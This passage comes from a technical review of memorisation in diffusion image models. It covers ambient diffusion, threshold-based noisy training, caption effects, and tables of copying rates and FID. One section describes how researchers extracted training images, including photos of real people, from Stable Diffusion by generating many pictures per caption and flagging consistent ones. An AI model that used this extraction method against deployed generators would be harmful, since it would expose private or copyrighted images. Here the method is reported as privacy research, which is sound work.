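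Daras and colleagues prove that a denoiser that is correct above the data's noise level and consistent at all levels must be the true one. The proof assumes that the denoiser returns its input unchanged at zero noise and that its score is the gradient of some function. It also assumes that the model learns the denoiser perfectly above the data's noise level, and nobody has worked out how errors there affect lower noise levels. Training with the consistency condition takes about three times as long, because each step has to run part of the generation process.

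### What Stable Diffusion XL restores

*Consistent Diffusion Meets Tweedie* also reports evidence that Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), a model trained in the ordinary way, memorised some images. Daras and colleagues took 10,000 random images from LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, damaged them heavily, and had SDXL restore them. In one test they masked whole faces or large objects and supplied the original captions. Some restorations matched the originals almost pixel for pixel, which is hard to explain unless the model had stored those images. Blank captions did not seem to work in this test. In the other test they compressed each image with SDXL's encoder and added strong noise, and the model produced near-duplicates even with blank captions.

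Similarities above 0.95 were much more common in the noise test than among images generated from prompts, the usual way to look for copies. SDXL's training set is not public, so the presence of these images in it is inferred from how accurately the model restored them. The noise test also gives the model more information than a prompt does, since the noisy input still contains some of the original. Even so, counts based on prompts probably understate how much a model has stored.

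They then fine-tuned SDXL on FFHQ, a collection of face photographs, and used the noise test on their own method. A model fine-tuned on images with a noise level of 0.85 restored the training faces less closely than one fine-tuned on clean images. With the consistency condition, its FID was comparable to the clean-image model's, but at a noise level of 0.98 the FID was worse. In preliminary experiments with fewer than 100 images, the ambient loss did not work at all. This is a serious limitation, because copying is most likely on small datasets.

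### Copying and quality on the same faces

Shah, Kalavasis and colleagues (2026), in *Does Generation Require Memorization?*, measured copying and image quality for each method. They trained models from scratch on 300, 1,000 or 3,000 FFHQ photographs that were intact, masked or noisy. For these faces, they treated a DINOv2 similarity above 0.85 as a possible copy and one above 0.9 as an exact copy.

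| Training images | Condition | FID | Similarity above 0.85 | Similarity above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | intact | 16.2 | 63.4% | 47.9% |
| 300 | masked | 23.4 | 53.7% | 30.3% |
| 300 | noisy | 27.9 | 29.1% | 10.6% |
| 1,000 | intact | 12.3 | 55.4% | 33.9% |
| 1,000 | masked | 15.7 | 38.7% | 10.1% |
| 1,000 | noisy | 25.6 | 14.8% | 6.5% |
| 3,000 | intact | 6.4 | 21.6% | 0.5% |
| 3,000 | masked | 7.4 | 19.7% | 0.4% |
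| 3,000 | noisy | 16.3 | 12.1% | 0.4% |

With 1,000 photographs, masking removes about 70 per cent of the exact copies and worsens the FID by 3.5 points. Noise removes about 80 per cent but doubles the FID. Masking looks like the better trade-off, though the table has only one setting for each method, and stronger masking or weaker noise might change the ranking.

With 300 photographs, 30 per cent of the images generated by the model trained on masked faces still count as exact copies. This is strong evidence against the claim that a model cannot reproduce an image it never received whole. A DINOv2 similarity of 0.9 does not mean that every pixel matches, so the model may have combined the visible parts of a face with invented detail, but this would probably still concern the person photographed. With 3,000 photographs there is little copying to prevent, and training on noisy images worsens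 FID by ten points while reducing copying by only 0.1 percentage points.

Shah and colleagues computed the FID against 50,000 photographs, unlike Gu and colleagues in their weight-decay experiments, so the worse scores are not due only to the loss of copies. The copying rates may be slightly too low, since a blurred copy probably looks less like its source than a sharp one does.

Models trained on noisy images can still memorise and reproduce those noisy images. Shah and colleagues prove that a perfect minimiser of the ambient loss generates exactly its noisy training images at the data's noise level. It therefore matters that each photograph gets its noise only once, before training. If the procedure drew new noise in every pass, the network could learn the clean photograph, because with $\sigma_n = 0.2$ the average of 100 noisy versions would give each pixel to within about 0.02.

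### Why the detail disappears

Without the consistency condition, generation can finish in two ways once it reaches the data's noise level. It can continue using the network at lower noise levels, where the network has had no training, or stop and output the network's current estimate. That estimate is an average over all the clean images that fit the noisy one, so it keeps the broad shapes but loses fine texture.

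In a rough calculation using the bell-curve denoiser, the estimate at noise level $\sigma$ keeps a fraction $\tau/(\tau+\sigma^2)$ of the variance of an image feature, where $\tau$ is that variance. At $\sigma=0.2$, a strong feature with a standard deviation of 1, such as the contrast between a face and its background, keeps 96 per cent of its variance, while skin texture with a standard deviation of 0.1 keeps 20 per cent.

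Daras, Cherapanamjeri and Daskalakis (2024) compared these options in *How much is a noisy image worth?* by training models from scratch on images with a noise level of 0.2. The table gives the FIDs.

| Dataset | Clean data | Noisy, generation run to zero | Noisy, generation stopped early | Noisy, with consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 60.7 | 12.1 | 11.9 |
| CelebA-HQ | 2.4 | 61.1 | 13.9 | 13.0 |
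| ImageNet | 1.4 | 18.1 | 6.0 | 5.3 |

Enforcing consistency helps more when the noise is weak. At a noise level of 0.05 on CIFAR-10, it lowers the FID from 4.5 to 2.8. At 0.2 it adds little to early stopping, and training on even 1.3 million noisy ImageNet photographs gives far worse results than training on clean ones.

In principle, enough noisy images determine the distribution of clean images completely, but fine detail has only a faint effect on noisy data. Suppose some detail always takes one of two values, $-0.05$ or $+0.05$. A handful of clean examples is enough to distinguish this from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance. With added noise of standard deviation 0.2, the two cases still have the same mean, variance and symmetry, and first differ in their average fourth power. By a standard formula for sampling error, it takes about 500,000 noisy examples before that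 difference is as large as the error.

Daras and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for data that consist of $k$ distinct points in a space of many dimensions, where every observation contains some noise and the cleanest have a noise level of 1. An observation with noise level $\sigma$ is worth $1/\sigma^4$ of one of the cleanest for finding the general region in which the points lie, but only $1/\sigma^{4k-2}$ for locating the individual points. At $\sigma = 2$, finding the region takes 16 times as many observations as at noise level 1, whatever the number of points. Locating the points takes 64 times as many if there are two and about 260,000 times as many if there are five. Daras and colleagues also show that no method can do fundamentally better. They warn against reading too much into the model, and photographs are not a handful of points, but it does fit the poor results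 on ImageNet. Recovering the lost detail from noisy data alone would probably take far more images than any existing collection contains.

### Adding some clean images

Adding a few clean images to a noisy training set helps much more than adding a larger number of noisy ones. *How much is a noisy image worth?* trains the network on clean images at every noise level and on noisy images, through the ambient loss, only at levels above their own. With 10 per cent clean data and 90 per cent at a noise level of 0.2, the FID was 2.8 on CIFAR-10 and 1.7 on ImageNet, close to the 2.0 and 1.4 for entirely clean data. The clean tenth alone gave 17.3 and 10.6. On CIFAR-10, even 1 per cent clean data with the rest noisy gave 3.5. When at least a tenth of the images were clean, 1.5 to 1.75 noisy images at the 0.2 level could replace one clean image.

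This recovers most of the quality, but the original claim no longer holds because the model now receives some intact images. Below the noise level of the corrupted images, the model learns only from the intact ones, and a small set is easier to memorise than a large one. The experiments measure FID, not copying, so the size of this risk is unknown. Shah and colleagues' method uses noisy data only at high noise levels, on the argument that memorising at low noise levels need not lead to copies.

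Since then, the group has mostly studied how to train good models on cheap or imperfect data. In *Ambient Diffusion Omni*, Daras, Klivans and colleagues (2025) handled unknown kinds of damage, such as blur or compression. Noise hides fine detail first, so blurred and sharp photographs become indistinguishable once both have enough noise. They train a classifier to tell noisy blurred images from noisy sharp ones, and use each blurred image only above the noise level at which the classifier fails. On CIFAR-10, with a tenth of the images intact and the rest heavily blurred, this gave an FID of 6.2, compared with 8.8 for training on the intact tenth alone and 45.3 for treating all the images alike. Masked images are difficult for this method because a hole remains visible until the noise is very strong, and by then the picture contains little of use.

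Daras and colleagues say that the method memorises significantly less, and that this is why it improved FID on ImageNet more against held-out images than against training images. For their largest model without guidance, FID stayed at 1.91 against training images but fell from 2.88 to 2.78 against held-out images. This difference is weak evidence of reduced memorisation, because Marion and Wu found that the two kinds of FID hardly differ even in models that copy training images.

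*Ambient Dataloops* (Rodriguez-Munoz, Daspit and colleagues, 2026) uses the trained model to clean its own training set. After each round of training, the model removes some of the noise from the stored images, and the next round treats the results as less noisy images. Removing all the noise at once would turn the model's mistakes into training data. The researchers report better images and protein designs than with earlier methods for corrupted data, but each round requires restoring the whole dataset and training again, and too many rounds make the model worse. They acknowledge that processing cannot add information about the true distribution, and suggest that it only makes the existing information easier to learn. By the same reasoning, the cleaned images should reveal no more about a particular original than the noisy dataset did, although they give the network sharper images to memorise.

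*Ambient Discrete Diffusion* (Kleutgens, Tec and colleagues, October 2026) applies the idea to text and protein sequences, where the model learns to restore masked symbols instead of removing Gaussian noise. Even when almost all of a text is masked, a single specialised word can reveal which field it comes from. Related texts from another field therefore mislead the model at high noise levels, where blurred photographs are useful. At low noise levels the unmasked words already show the field, and the related texts can teach grammar and spelling, so the method uses them only there. When a protein model was fine-tuned this way on a family of 197 sequences, the share of generated proteins that were new, able to fold and members of the family nearly doubled compared with standard fine-tuning.

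## Corrupting images only at high noise levels

Models trained only on noisy images copy less, but their pictures lose fine detail because the models get no training below the data's noise level. Shah and colleagues therefore train on noisy images at high noise levels and clean images at low ones. They reason that generation settles a picture's composition early, while the noise is strong, and adds texture later. A model that avoids copying in the early stage could take its textures from the training images and still produce a new picture. On small datasets, the method produces fewer copies than ordinary training at about the same image quality, but the theory behind it has a large gap.

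### The training procedure

The method has one setting, a threshold noise level $\sigma_n$. Before training starts, the procedure makes one noisy copy of every training image by adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma_n$, and stores it. Each training step then works as follows:

1. Draw a batch at random from the clean images and the noisy copies together, so that each makes up about half of it.
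2. For each clean image, pick a noise level below $\sigma_n$, add that much noise, and apply the ordinary loss, which compares the network's estimate with the clean image.
3. For each noisy copy, pick a noise level $\sigma$ above $\sigma_n$ and add noise of variance $\sigma^2-\sigma_n^2$ to reach it. Then apply the ambient loss, which combines the network's estimate with its input and compares the result with the stored copy.

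If $\sigma_n = 2$, a training step at $\sigma = 5$ adds noise of standard deviation 4.6 to a stored copy, while a step at $\sigma = 1$ adds noise to the clean photograph. One network learns both noise ranges, and generation runs from the highest noise level down to zero as usual. Unlike training with the consistency condition, this method needs no extra network evaluations.

Below the noise threshold, the network gets the same training as an ordinary diffusion model, so it should learn fine detail equally well. Copying at this stage may do little harm. In *Ambient Diffusion Omni*, Daras and colleagues found that a network needs only a small crop of an image to remove weak noise, and more of the image as the noise gets stronger. It learns mostly edges and textures from small crops, and many images share these.

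Above the noise threshold, the loss uses no clean images. Shah and colleagues show the effect by giving several models the same very noisy inputs, at $\sigma = 17$ and $\sigma = 8$. Many pictures could fit inputs this noisy, but an ordinary model trained on 300 images returned a sharp estimate of just one. Their model, also trained on 300 images, returned a blur, as did an ordinary model trained on 52,000.

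### One noisy copy of each image

Shah and colleagues' lemma, that a perfect minimiser of the ambient loss reproduces its noisy training images, takes only a few lines to prove in the notation used here. At a noisy image $x$, the ambient loss is smallest when the combination of estimate and input equals $\bar x$, the average of the stored noisy copies, with each one weighted by the probability that it lies underneath $x$. Solving for the estimate and putting it into the identity for the score gives

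$$s(x;\sigma) = \frac{\bar x - x}{\sigma^2-\sigma_n^2} .$$

This is the empirical score of the dataset of noisy copies at noise level $\sqrt{\sigma^2-\sigma_n^2}$, which reaches zero when $\sigma$ falls to $\sigma_n$. Generation therefore converges on one of the noisy copies at that threshold, just as ordinary generation converges on a training image at zero noise.

This is also why the procedure adds noise to each image only once. If it drew new noise in every pass, $\bar x$ would average over all possible noisy versions of each image, and the perfect solution would be the ordinary empirical denoiser for the clean images.

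With $m$ independently noised copies of an image, a perfect model would reproduce all of them, and averaging them would recover the original with a squared error of $\sigma_n^2/m$ per pixel value. At $\sigma_n = 2$, the typical error falls from 2 with one copy to 0.2 with 100. With only one copy, generating more images at the threshold returns the same copy, so averaging does not reduce the error.

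Shah and colleagues express the difference as mutual information, which measures how much information one quantity gives about another. For a single training image whose values follow a bell curve, they state that $m$ samples from a perfect ordinary model at the threshold give $m$ times as much information about the image as $m$ samples from their model. That factor is too large, because repeated noisy views of one image mostly give the same information. If signal and noise are equally strong, one view gives 0.5 bits per pixel value and 100 views give 3.3 bits, rather than the 50 bits their factor implies. Their conclusion still holds, since the information from the ordinary model grows without limit as $m$ increases.

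A single noisy copy reveals more of the image than the noise in each pixel suggests. Averaging the 192 values in an 8 by 8 block of a CIFAR-10 photograph reduces the noise's standard deviation from 2 to about 0.14, so the rough layout of light and dark survives. A model that reproduced the noisy copies exactly would also reproduce this layout, even though the method is meant to prevent the model from copying composition.

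### The conjecture

The lemma covers generation only down to the threshold. Below it, Shah and colleagues conjecture that, under reasonable smoothness assumptions, generation can avoid producing copies when the high-noise stage has not memorised, even if the low-noise stage has. They note that the method lacks an end-to-end analysis.

The conjecture is false if the low-noise stage is exact, because generation then ends at a training image from almost any start. For example, if the training points $-1$ and $+1$ have noisy copies $-0.3$ and $0.6$ at $\sigma_n = 1$, a perfect high-noise stage ends at one of the two noisy copies. The exact denoiser then takes $-0.3$ to $-1$ and $0.6$ to $+1$. The conjecture therefore depends on its smoothness assumptions, which have to describe how a real network differs from the exact solution.

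In high dimensions, a noisy copy of an image can usually be matched to its original. *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models* (2024) shows that if a training image is noised for less than a "collapse time", generating from the noisy version with the exact empirical score returns the same image with probability one. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* found that the perfect denoiser still puts about 95 per cent of its weight on one image at a noise level of 2.25. Shah and colleagues got their best results with thresholds between 0.4 and 4, although on a different dataset.

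New images must therefore arise because the network fails to fit one of the two stages exactly. Shah and colleagues emphasise the high-noise stage, arguing that noisy copies are hard to memorise because noise cannot be compressed. However, a network with tens of millions of weights probably has room to store the noise. Recording the noise in a CIFAR-10 copy to within a tenth of its strength takes about 3.3 bits for each of the 3,072 values, or 1.3 kilobytes, which makes about 400 kilobytes for 300 images. Fitting the noise may instead take longer than fitting the pictures, in which case the benefit would shrink with longer training.

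There is better evidence that the low-noise stage falls short of the exact solution. *Two Calm Ends* compared two EDM models, one trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, which copied training images in 92 per cent of its samples, and one trained on all 50,000, which did not copy. The paper then swapped one model for the other over part of the noise range and counted the copies among 256 generated images.

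| Range with the other model | Copies, mostly the 1,000-image model | Copies, mostly the 50,000-image model |
|---|---|---|
| none | 92.2% | 0% |
| above 8.4 | 93.0% | 0% |
| 0.14 to 8.4 | 0% | 92.2% |
| below 0.14 | 91.0% | 0% |

Using the copying model below 0.14 did no harm when the other model handled everything above it. This matches the conjecture, but at a much lower threshold than Shah and colleagues use.

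*Two Calm Ends* attributes the result to the small region covered by low-noise training. In $d$ dimensions, nearly all noisy versions of an image lie in a thin shell at a distance of about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ from it. At $\sigma = 0.14$ on CIFAR-10 that distance is about 8, so the shells around different photographs hardly ever overlap, and the network gets no training between them. Nothing strongly pushes a sample that arrives there towards a training image. At $\sigma = 2$ the distance is about 110 and the shells cover much more of the space, so the explanation supports a threshold of that size less well.

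### Why rare examples invite memorisation

Shah and colleagues also ask whether a model has to memorise to be accurate, adapting Vitaly Feldman's 2020 argument about classifiers. Many datasets contain a long tail of small subpopulations, such as unusual dog breeds, some with only one photograph among the $n$ training images. One photograph is not enough to tell whether the breed makes up a millionth of all photographs or about one in $n$. Memorising it gains almost nothing in the first case but improves results for the whole breed in the second, so the best classifier memorises such examples.

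In the version for diffusion models, the data are a mixture of subpopulations with unknown frequencies. For a fixed noise level, Shah and colleagues prove that

$$\text{error} \;\ge\; \text{error on unseen data} + \tau_1 \times \text{error on single examples},$$

where the single examples are training images that are the only representatives of their subpopulations. With $a$ as the frequency of a random subpopulation, the coefficient is

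$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,[a^2(1-a)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb{E}\,[a(1-a)^{n-1}]} .$$

This is the average frequency of a subpopulation that appears exactly once among $n$ training images. Suppose that $n = 1{,}000$, and that half of the subpopulations have a frequency of one in a thousand and half have a frequency of one in a million. Each of the more common subpopulations appears exactly once with a probability of 37 per cent, and each of the rarer ones with a probability of 0.1 per cent. An image that is the only one from its subpopulation is therefore almost certainly from a more common subpopulation, and $\tau_1$ is about 0.001. Failing to fit one such image adds about a thousandth of its error to the total, and a dataset may contain hundreds of them.

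Noise weakens this reason to memorise because it makes subpopulations overlap. Shah and colleagues treat two nearly indistinguishable subpopulations as one and add their frequencies. After enough merging, few subpopulations appear only once, and $\tau_1$ becomes small. At low noise the subpopulations stay separate and the reason to memorise remains, which is the theoretical reason for using clean images there.

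The noise needed to merge subpopulations depends on how different they are. Shah and colleagues measure the difference by total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Their formal lemmas start from pairs of bell curves at a distance of 1/600, which overlap almost completely before any noise is added. Well-separated bell curves need far more noise to merge. Their total variation distance falls to 0.1 only when the noise level is about four times the distance between their centres. If the centres are 10 standard deviations apart, the total variation distance is still 0.77 at a noise level of 4 standard deviations. It is therefore an open question whether breeds of dog or types of car merge at the thresholds used in the experiments.

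The bound also concerns the denoising error at one noise level, but a generated image depends on the estimates at all noise levels. Because it is a lower bound, a small $\tau_1$ removes one reason to memorise but does not prove that a model can do well without memorising. Nor does the bound predict what training does in practice, since memorising gives the lowest training loss at every noise level, whether or not the data contain rare examples.

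### Copies at equal quality

Shah and colleagues trained models from scratch on 300, 1,000 and 3,000 images from CIFAR-10, FFHQ and Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class reduced version of ImageNet. They left out the 300-image case for Tiny ImageNet because some classes would have had no images. They tuned the threshold until the FID roughly matched that of an ordinary model, then compared the copying. They chose cut-offs in DINOv2 similarity for each dataset. On CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, the cut-offs are 0.925 for partial copies and 0.95 for exact copies, and on FFHQ they are 0.875 and 0.9. In the table, the first number in each cell is for ordinary training and the second for their method.

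| Dataset | Training images | FID | Partial or exact copies | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 300 | 25.1 → 23.9 | 67.2% → 20.2% | 56.6% → 9.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 10.5 → 10.4 | 58.0% → 47.3% | 43.4% → 26.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,000 | 14.7 → 14.3 | 11.9% → 11.4% | 0.08% → 0.06% |
| FFHQ | 300 | 16.2 → 15.1 | 55.5% → 40.0% | 47.9% → 29.9% |
| FFHQ | 1,000 | 12.3 → 11.3 | 43.8% → 17.5% | 33.9% → 7.5% |
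| FFHQ | 3,000 | 6.4 → 6.5 | 5.0% → 4.5% | 0.5% → 0.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1,000 | 50.2 → 47.2 | 41.7% → 15.6% | 25.9% → 5.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 3,000 | 40.7 → 39.9 | 12.3% → 9.4% | 6.1% → 4.0% |

Copying falls in every row, and the FID improves in all but one. This is unusual, since weight decay and training on corrupted images alone both lower copying but worsen the FID. On CIFAR-10, the share of partial or exact copies falls by 70 per cent with 300 images but by only 18 per cent with 1,000. On FFHQ, exact copies fall by 38 per cent with 300 images and by 78 per cent with 1,000. With 3,000 images, there is little room for improvement on either dataset.

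The method reduces copying but does not eliminate it. With 300 faces, it produces as many exact copies as training on masked faces and about three times as many as training on noisy faces alone, but its FID is much better than with either. With 1,000 faces, it produces only slightly more exact copies than training on noisy faces alone, and its FID is less than half as high.

On CIFAR-10, both methods have a worse FID with 3,000 images than with 1,000, although more data should help. Something other than the number of images probably differed between these runs, so it is safer to compare the methods only at the same number of images.

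Tuning the threshold would also be harder in practice than in the experiments. Someone with only 300 images has no reference set of 50,000 for computing the FID, so they would have to choose the threshold another way. For text-to-image models, the method achieves little unless another technique deals with memorised captions.

### Choosing the threshold

On the 300 FFHQ faces, Shah and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.1 to 10. Values between 0.4 and 4 gave the best trade-offs, meaning that no other setting they tried had both a better FID and fewer copies. With a threshold of 4, the FID nearly matched that of an ordinary model trained on 1,000 images. Much lower or much higher thresholds led back to the results of ordinary training.

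If the threshold is very low, the noisy copies are almost clean. At $\sigma_n = 0.1$, the noise is a fifth as strong as the variation in pixel values, so a model that memorises the copies has memorised the photographs with slight noise. If the threshold is very high, most of generation happens below it, where the network trains on clean images with the ordinary loss and can still memorise them.

The threshold should therefore be below the noise levels at which generation commits to one training image, but high enough for the noise to hide something. *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026), a survey, describes how a sample generated with the exact empirical score first commits to a broad group of images and later to an individual training image. Avoiding the second commitment would take a number of training images that grows exponentially with the dimension.

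An experiment with flow matching, a close relative of diffusion, roughly locates the commitment. *On the Closed-Form of Flow Matching* (2025) builds a generator that follows the exact solution for the first part of the path from noise to image and a trained network for the rest. When the exact part covered up to 20 per cent of the path, the images were as far from the training data as the network's own. From 40 per cent onwards, they were almost the same as images from the exact solution alone. If the path mixes noise and image in the usual linear way, these points correspond to noise levels of about 4 and 1.5, so the outcome was largely fixed by the time the noise had fallen to 1.5.

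Results from the 1,000-image CIFAR-10 model in *Two Calm Ends* agree reasonably well. The share of copies among its single-step estimates from noisy test images peaked at about 26 per cent, at noise levels between 1.1 and 5.3. A threshold of 10 would leave that whole range to ordinary training. Lowering the threshold to 2 would leave only the part below 2, which may be one reason many copies remain in Shah and colleagues' results.

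*Two Calm Ends* also proposes a way to find the range from the data, using two quantities. One is the largest weight that the perfect denoiser gives to any training image, averaged over noisy training images. The other is coverage, the probability that a noisy version of an unseen image falls inside the shell of at least one training image. At high noise the weights are spread out, and at low noise the coverage is poor. Between them, both quantities are high, so the network learns to return particular training images on inputs it will meet during generation. This "danger zone" was about 1 to 5 for CIFAR-10 cars and 0.55 to 1.3 for small greyscale faces, so a threshold that suits one dataset may not suit another.

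Nobody seems to have independently repeated the experiments of Shah and colleagues. The nearest extension is a method from *Two Calm Ends* that leaves the danger zone out of training. When trained on 2,000 CIFAR-10 cars, an ordinary EDM model produced 78.8 per cent copies with an FID of 3.7. Skipping the noise levels from 1 to 5 cut the copies to 0.7 per cent and the FID to 2.35. A rival method, which adds 2,000 images of pure noise as a second class, gave 9.0 per cent copies and an FID of 2.6. Each measurement used only 1,024 generated images, and the FIDs are surprisingly low for so few, so they are best compared only with one another. The network must also interpolate its estimates for the skipped noise levels from neighbouring ones, and it's not clear that this would work as well on images more varied than cars.

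Copying also increased as the gap narrowed. On the greyscale faces, skipping steps 100 to 350 of the noise schedule left 9 per cent copies, skipping steps 100 to 275 left 13 per cent, and skipping steps 100 to 200 left 43 per cent. Gaps in the middle of the range gave the best balance between FID and copying.

Counting copies may miss part of the problem these methods address. Kaiser and Kollmann (2026), in *Beyond Sample Copying*, measured how much better EDM models and their successors, EDM2, denoise training images than unseen ones. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, this gap was largest at intermediate noise levels, and it grew with longer training, larger models and smaller datasets. As training continued, the models' estimates during generation also moved closer to the training images than to the unseen ones, whether or not any finished image was a copy. A similarity cut-off like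 the one Shah and colleagues use cannot detect this bias.

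## Captions, duplicates and fine-tuning

Most of the models in the previous sections generated images without a prompt, whereas Stable Diffusion and similar generators train on captioned images and generate from written prompts. Copying in these models seems to have two particular causes: images that occur many times in the training set, and captions so specific that each one leads to a single picture. Weight decay, dropout and image corruption do little about either cause, so some researchers prefer to change the captions, the duplicates or the choice of training examples.

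### Extracting images from Stable Diffusion

Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, tried to recover training images from Stable Diffusion by prompting it. They first looked for repeated images among its 160 million training examples. Comparing that many images pixel by pixel was impractical, so they used CLIP, a network that turns images and texts into comparable lists of numbers, and searched for images with nearly identical lists. They then generated 500 pictures from the caption of each of the 350,000 most repeated images, 175 million in total.

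Different starting noise gives different pictures for an ordinary prompt, but a memorised prompt keeps giving the same one. Nasr's team therefore flagged a prompt if at least 10 of its 500 pictures nearly matched one another. To compare two pictures, they cut each into 16 tiles and used the largest distance between corresponding tiles, because otherwise many pictures with the same grey background would have counted as alike.

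They ranked the flagged pictures by how closely they matched and checked them against the training set. The 50 top-ranked pictures were all copies. Further down the list, the total rose to 94 under a strict pixel-distance rule, and to 109 when they also counted near-copies that they recognised by eye. Those 109 copies amount to about one for every 3,200 captions, even though they had chosen the captions most likely to work. More than half of the copies were photographs of a recognisable person.

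Most of the copied images occurred at least 100 times in the training set. An image with 100 repeats still makes up less than one in a million training examples, so without a prompt, a model that reproduced its training set exactly would return it less than once in a million attempts. With the right caption, Stable Diffusion returned such an image in at least one attempt in 50. Repetition may explain why the model stored the image, but returning it this often depends on the caption.

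The same test on Imagen, a larger model that Google had not released, found copies for 23 of the 1,000 most repeated images. Repetition is not always necessary for memorisation, however. Nasr and colleagues also tried the 500 images least like the rest of Imagen's training set, and recovered three that occurred only once. The corresponding test on Stable Diffusion recovered none of 10,000 images. They attribute the difference to Imagen's greater capacity, longer training and smaller dataset.

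### How a caption leads to one image

As with class labels, the perfect denoiser averages only the training images that share the caption $c$:

$$D(x;\sigma,c)=\frac{\sum_{i:\,c_i=c} e^{-\lVert x-y_i\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}\,y_i}{\sum_{i:\,c_i=c} e^{-\lVert x-y_i\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}} .$$

If only one image $y$ has this caption, the formula reduces to $D=y$ for every noisy input and noise level. Generation then moves straight towards $y$ from any starting noise, which is the behaviour Nasr's team looked for.

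This also explains why smoothness does not help much. Weight decay and score smoothing are meant to soften the perfect denoiser's jumps at the borders between training images. When a caption is unique, the perfect denoiser returns the same image for any noisy input, so there are no jumps to soften. The network only has to store which picture belongs to which caption. With a score penalty, generation would still end at the same picture, but grainier.

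Gu and colleagues trained an EDM model on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs without labels, and it produced no copies after 12,000 epochs. They then trained the same kind of model but gave each photograph its own label, a number unrelated to the picture's content. Within the same number of epochs, more than 65 per cent of the generated images were copies.

Labels can increase copying even if they are neither unique nor meaningful. When 5,000 photographs all had the same label, about 10 per cent of the generated images were copies. With 1,000 labels assigned at random, so that about five photographs shared each label, the share rose above 90 per cent. Ten random labels led to about as much copying as the ten true classes. Labels seem to have this effect because they divide the dataset into small groups, which a network memorises much more easily than large ones. The true classes gave a better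 FID than random ones, perhaps because similar pictures are easier to learn together.

The result weakens the idea that a network copies less from a large dataset mainly because it has no room to store it. A model of roughly the same size stored much of CIFAR-10 once it had a label for each picture. The comparison is imperfect because the layer that processes the labels adds its own weights, possibly a separate set for each label. Even so, the unlabelled network probably lacked an easy way to tell which picture to return, rather than enough room to store them.

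Models trained without labels can still copy, although Gu's team found no copies. Nasr's team trained 16 unlabelled models on random halves of CIFAR-10 and found copies of 1,280 different training photographs among about a million generated images, or roughly one for every 820 images. Gu's team checked only 10,000 images and used the one-third rule, which misses copies of a photograph that occurs twice in the training set, because a perfect copy then has two equally close neighbours. Nasr's team instead compared the nearest distance with the average over the 50 nearest neighbours, so one duplicate makes little difference. Their models also trained on half as many photographs, which makes copying easier.

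### One caption or many

Somepalli and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on Imagenette, a set of photographs from ten ImageNet classes, with four kinds of caption: the same words for every image, the class name, a description of each image written by the captioning network BLIP, and six random tokens (words or parts of words) for each image. The model trained with identical captions copied least and the one trained with BLIP captions copied most. The BLIP model also had by far the best FID, at 17.7 compared with 40 to 47 for the others, but copying probably accounts for part of that lead because they computed the FID against the training images.

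Random captions led to less copying than BLIP captions, but in the CIFAR-10 experiment random labels led to as much copying as true ones. The difference may come from whether the part of the model that processes captions or labels was trained. Gu's team trained the label layer with the rest of the network, so it could learn to distinguish random labels. Stable Diffusion uses a separate text encoder to turn captions into numbers, and Somepalli and colleagues did not train this encoder at first. When they did, copying increased for all four kinds of caption, especially BLIP and random ones.

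A search of 8 million examples from LAION, Stable Diffusion's training collection, found about 50 images with at least 250 near-identical versions each. Stable Diffusion 1.4 copied some of these, but only where the versions had similar captions. Version 2.1, whose makers had removed many duplicates before training, copied hardly any of them, though it still produced the likely copies found with real users' prompts. Removing duplicates therefore reduces copying but does not eliminate it.

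A controlled experiment separated the two causes by repeating an image with its caption when training one set of models, and with 20 different BLIP captions when training another. Repeating the image with the same caption increased copying. Varying the captions reduced copying, and more repeats reduced it further, though the FID rose moderately at high levels of repetition. This remedy works only where prompts determine what the model returns, so it was not available for López Amado, Fumero and Locatello's CIFAR-10 model, which had no captions to vary and copied planted duplicates despite dropout.

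All these fine-tuning runs used a weight decay of 0.01, and the models still copied training images. This is weak evidence against weight decay, because at a learning rate of 0.000005, decay applied directly to the weights would have shrunk them by only half a per cent over 100,000 steps.

The models were also more likely to reproduce visually simple training images. In the runs on 10,000 LAION images, the similarity between a generated image and its closest training image correlated at about −0.3 with two measures of that training image's complexity. The correlation is modest, but it suggests checking logos and plain product pictures more carefully.

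### Corrupting the captions

Somepalli and colleagues next tried to break the link between captions and images during training. The table shows the five methods they tested on the 10,000 LAION images. Similarity is their dataset similarity score, based on the top 5 per cent of generated images. In the columns headed "repeats", training used some image-caption pairs five times as often as the rest.

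| Captions during training | Similarity, no repeats | Similarity, repeats | FID, no repeats | FID, repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.638 | 0.663 | 18.7 | 16.9 |
| Original plus 20 BLIP captions, chosen at random | 0.420 | 0.470 | 16.6 | 16.2 |
| Gaussian noise on the text embedding | 0.560 | 0.598 | 20.6 | 18.3 |
| Random words instead of the caption, 40% of the time | 0.565 | 0.580 | 16.0 | 15.6 |
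| A few random words added or substituted | 0.638 | 0.669 | 17.2 | 16.3 |
| A few words repeated | 0.614 | 0.644 | 16.7 | 16.3 |

Using many captions per image reduced copying most. FID also improved slightly, even though it compares generated images with training images and so favours copies. Copying fell partly because each pairing of image and caption was repeated less often. Training for 100,000 steps with 16 images per step uses each of the 10,000 images about 160 times, but with 21 captions per image, each pairing appears only about eight times. The images also matched their prompts almost as well, with a CLIP score of 30.3 compared with 30.5 for the original captions.

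The text embedding is the list of numbers that the text encoder produces from a caption. Adding noise to it works much like adding noise to the image. If $\tilde c$ is the noisy embedding and $\gamma$ the strength of the noise, the perfect denoiser weights each training image in proportion to

$$e^{-\lVert x-y_i\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}\;e^{-\lVert \tilde c-c_i\rVert^2/2\gamma^2} .$$

The network's input no longer fully determines the original caption, so the network averages over images with similar captions. This helps only if $\gamma$ is large enough to make one caption hard to distinguish from another. If a caption's nearest neighbour is $10\gamma$ away, the second factor still singles out one image almost every time.

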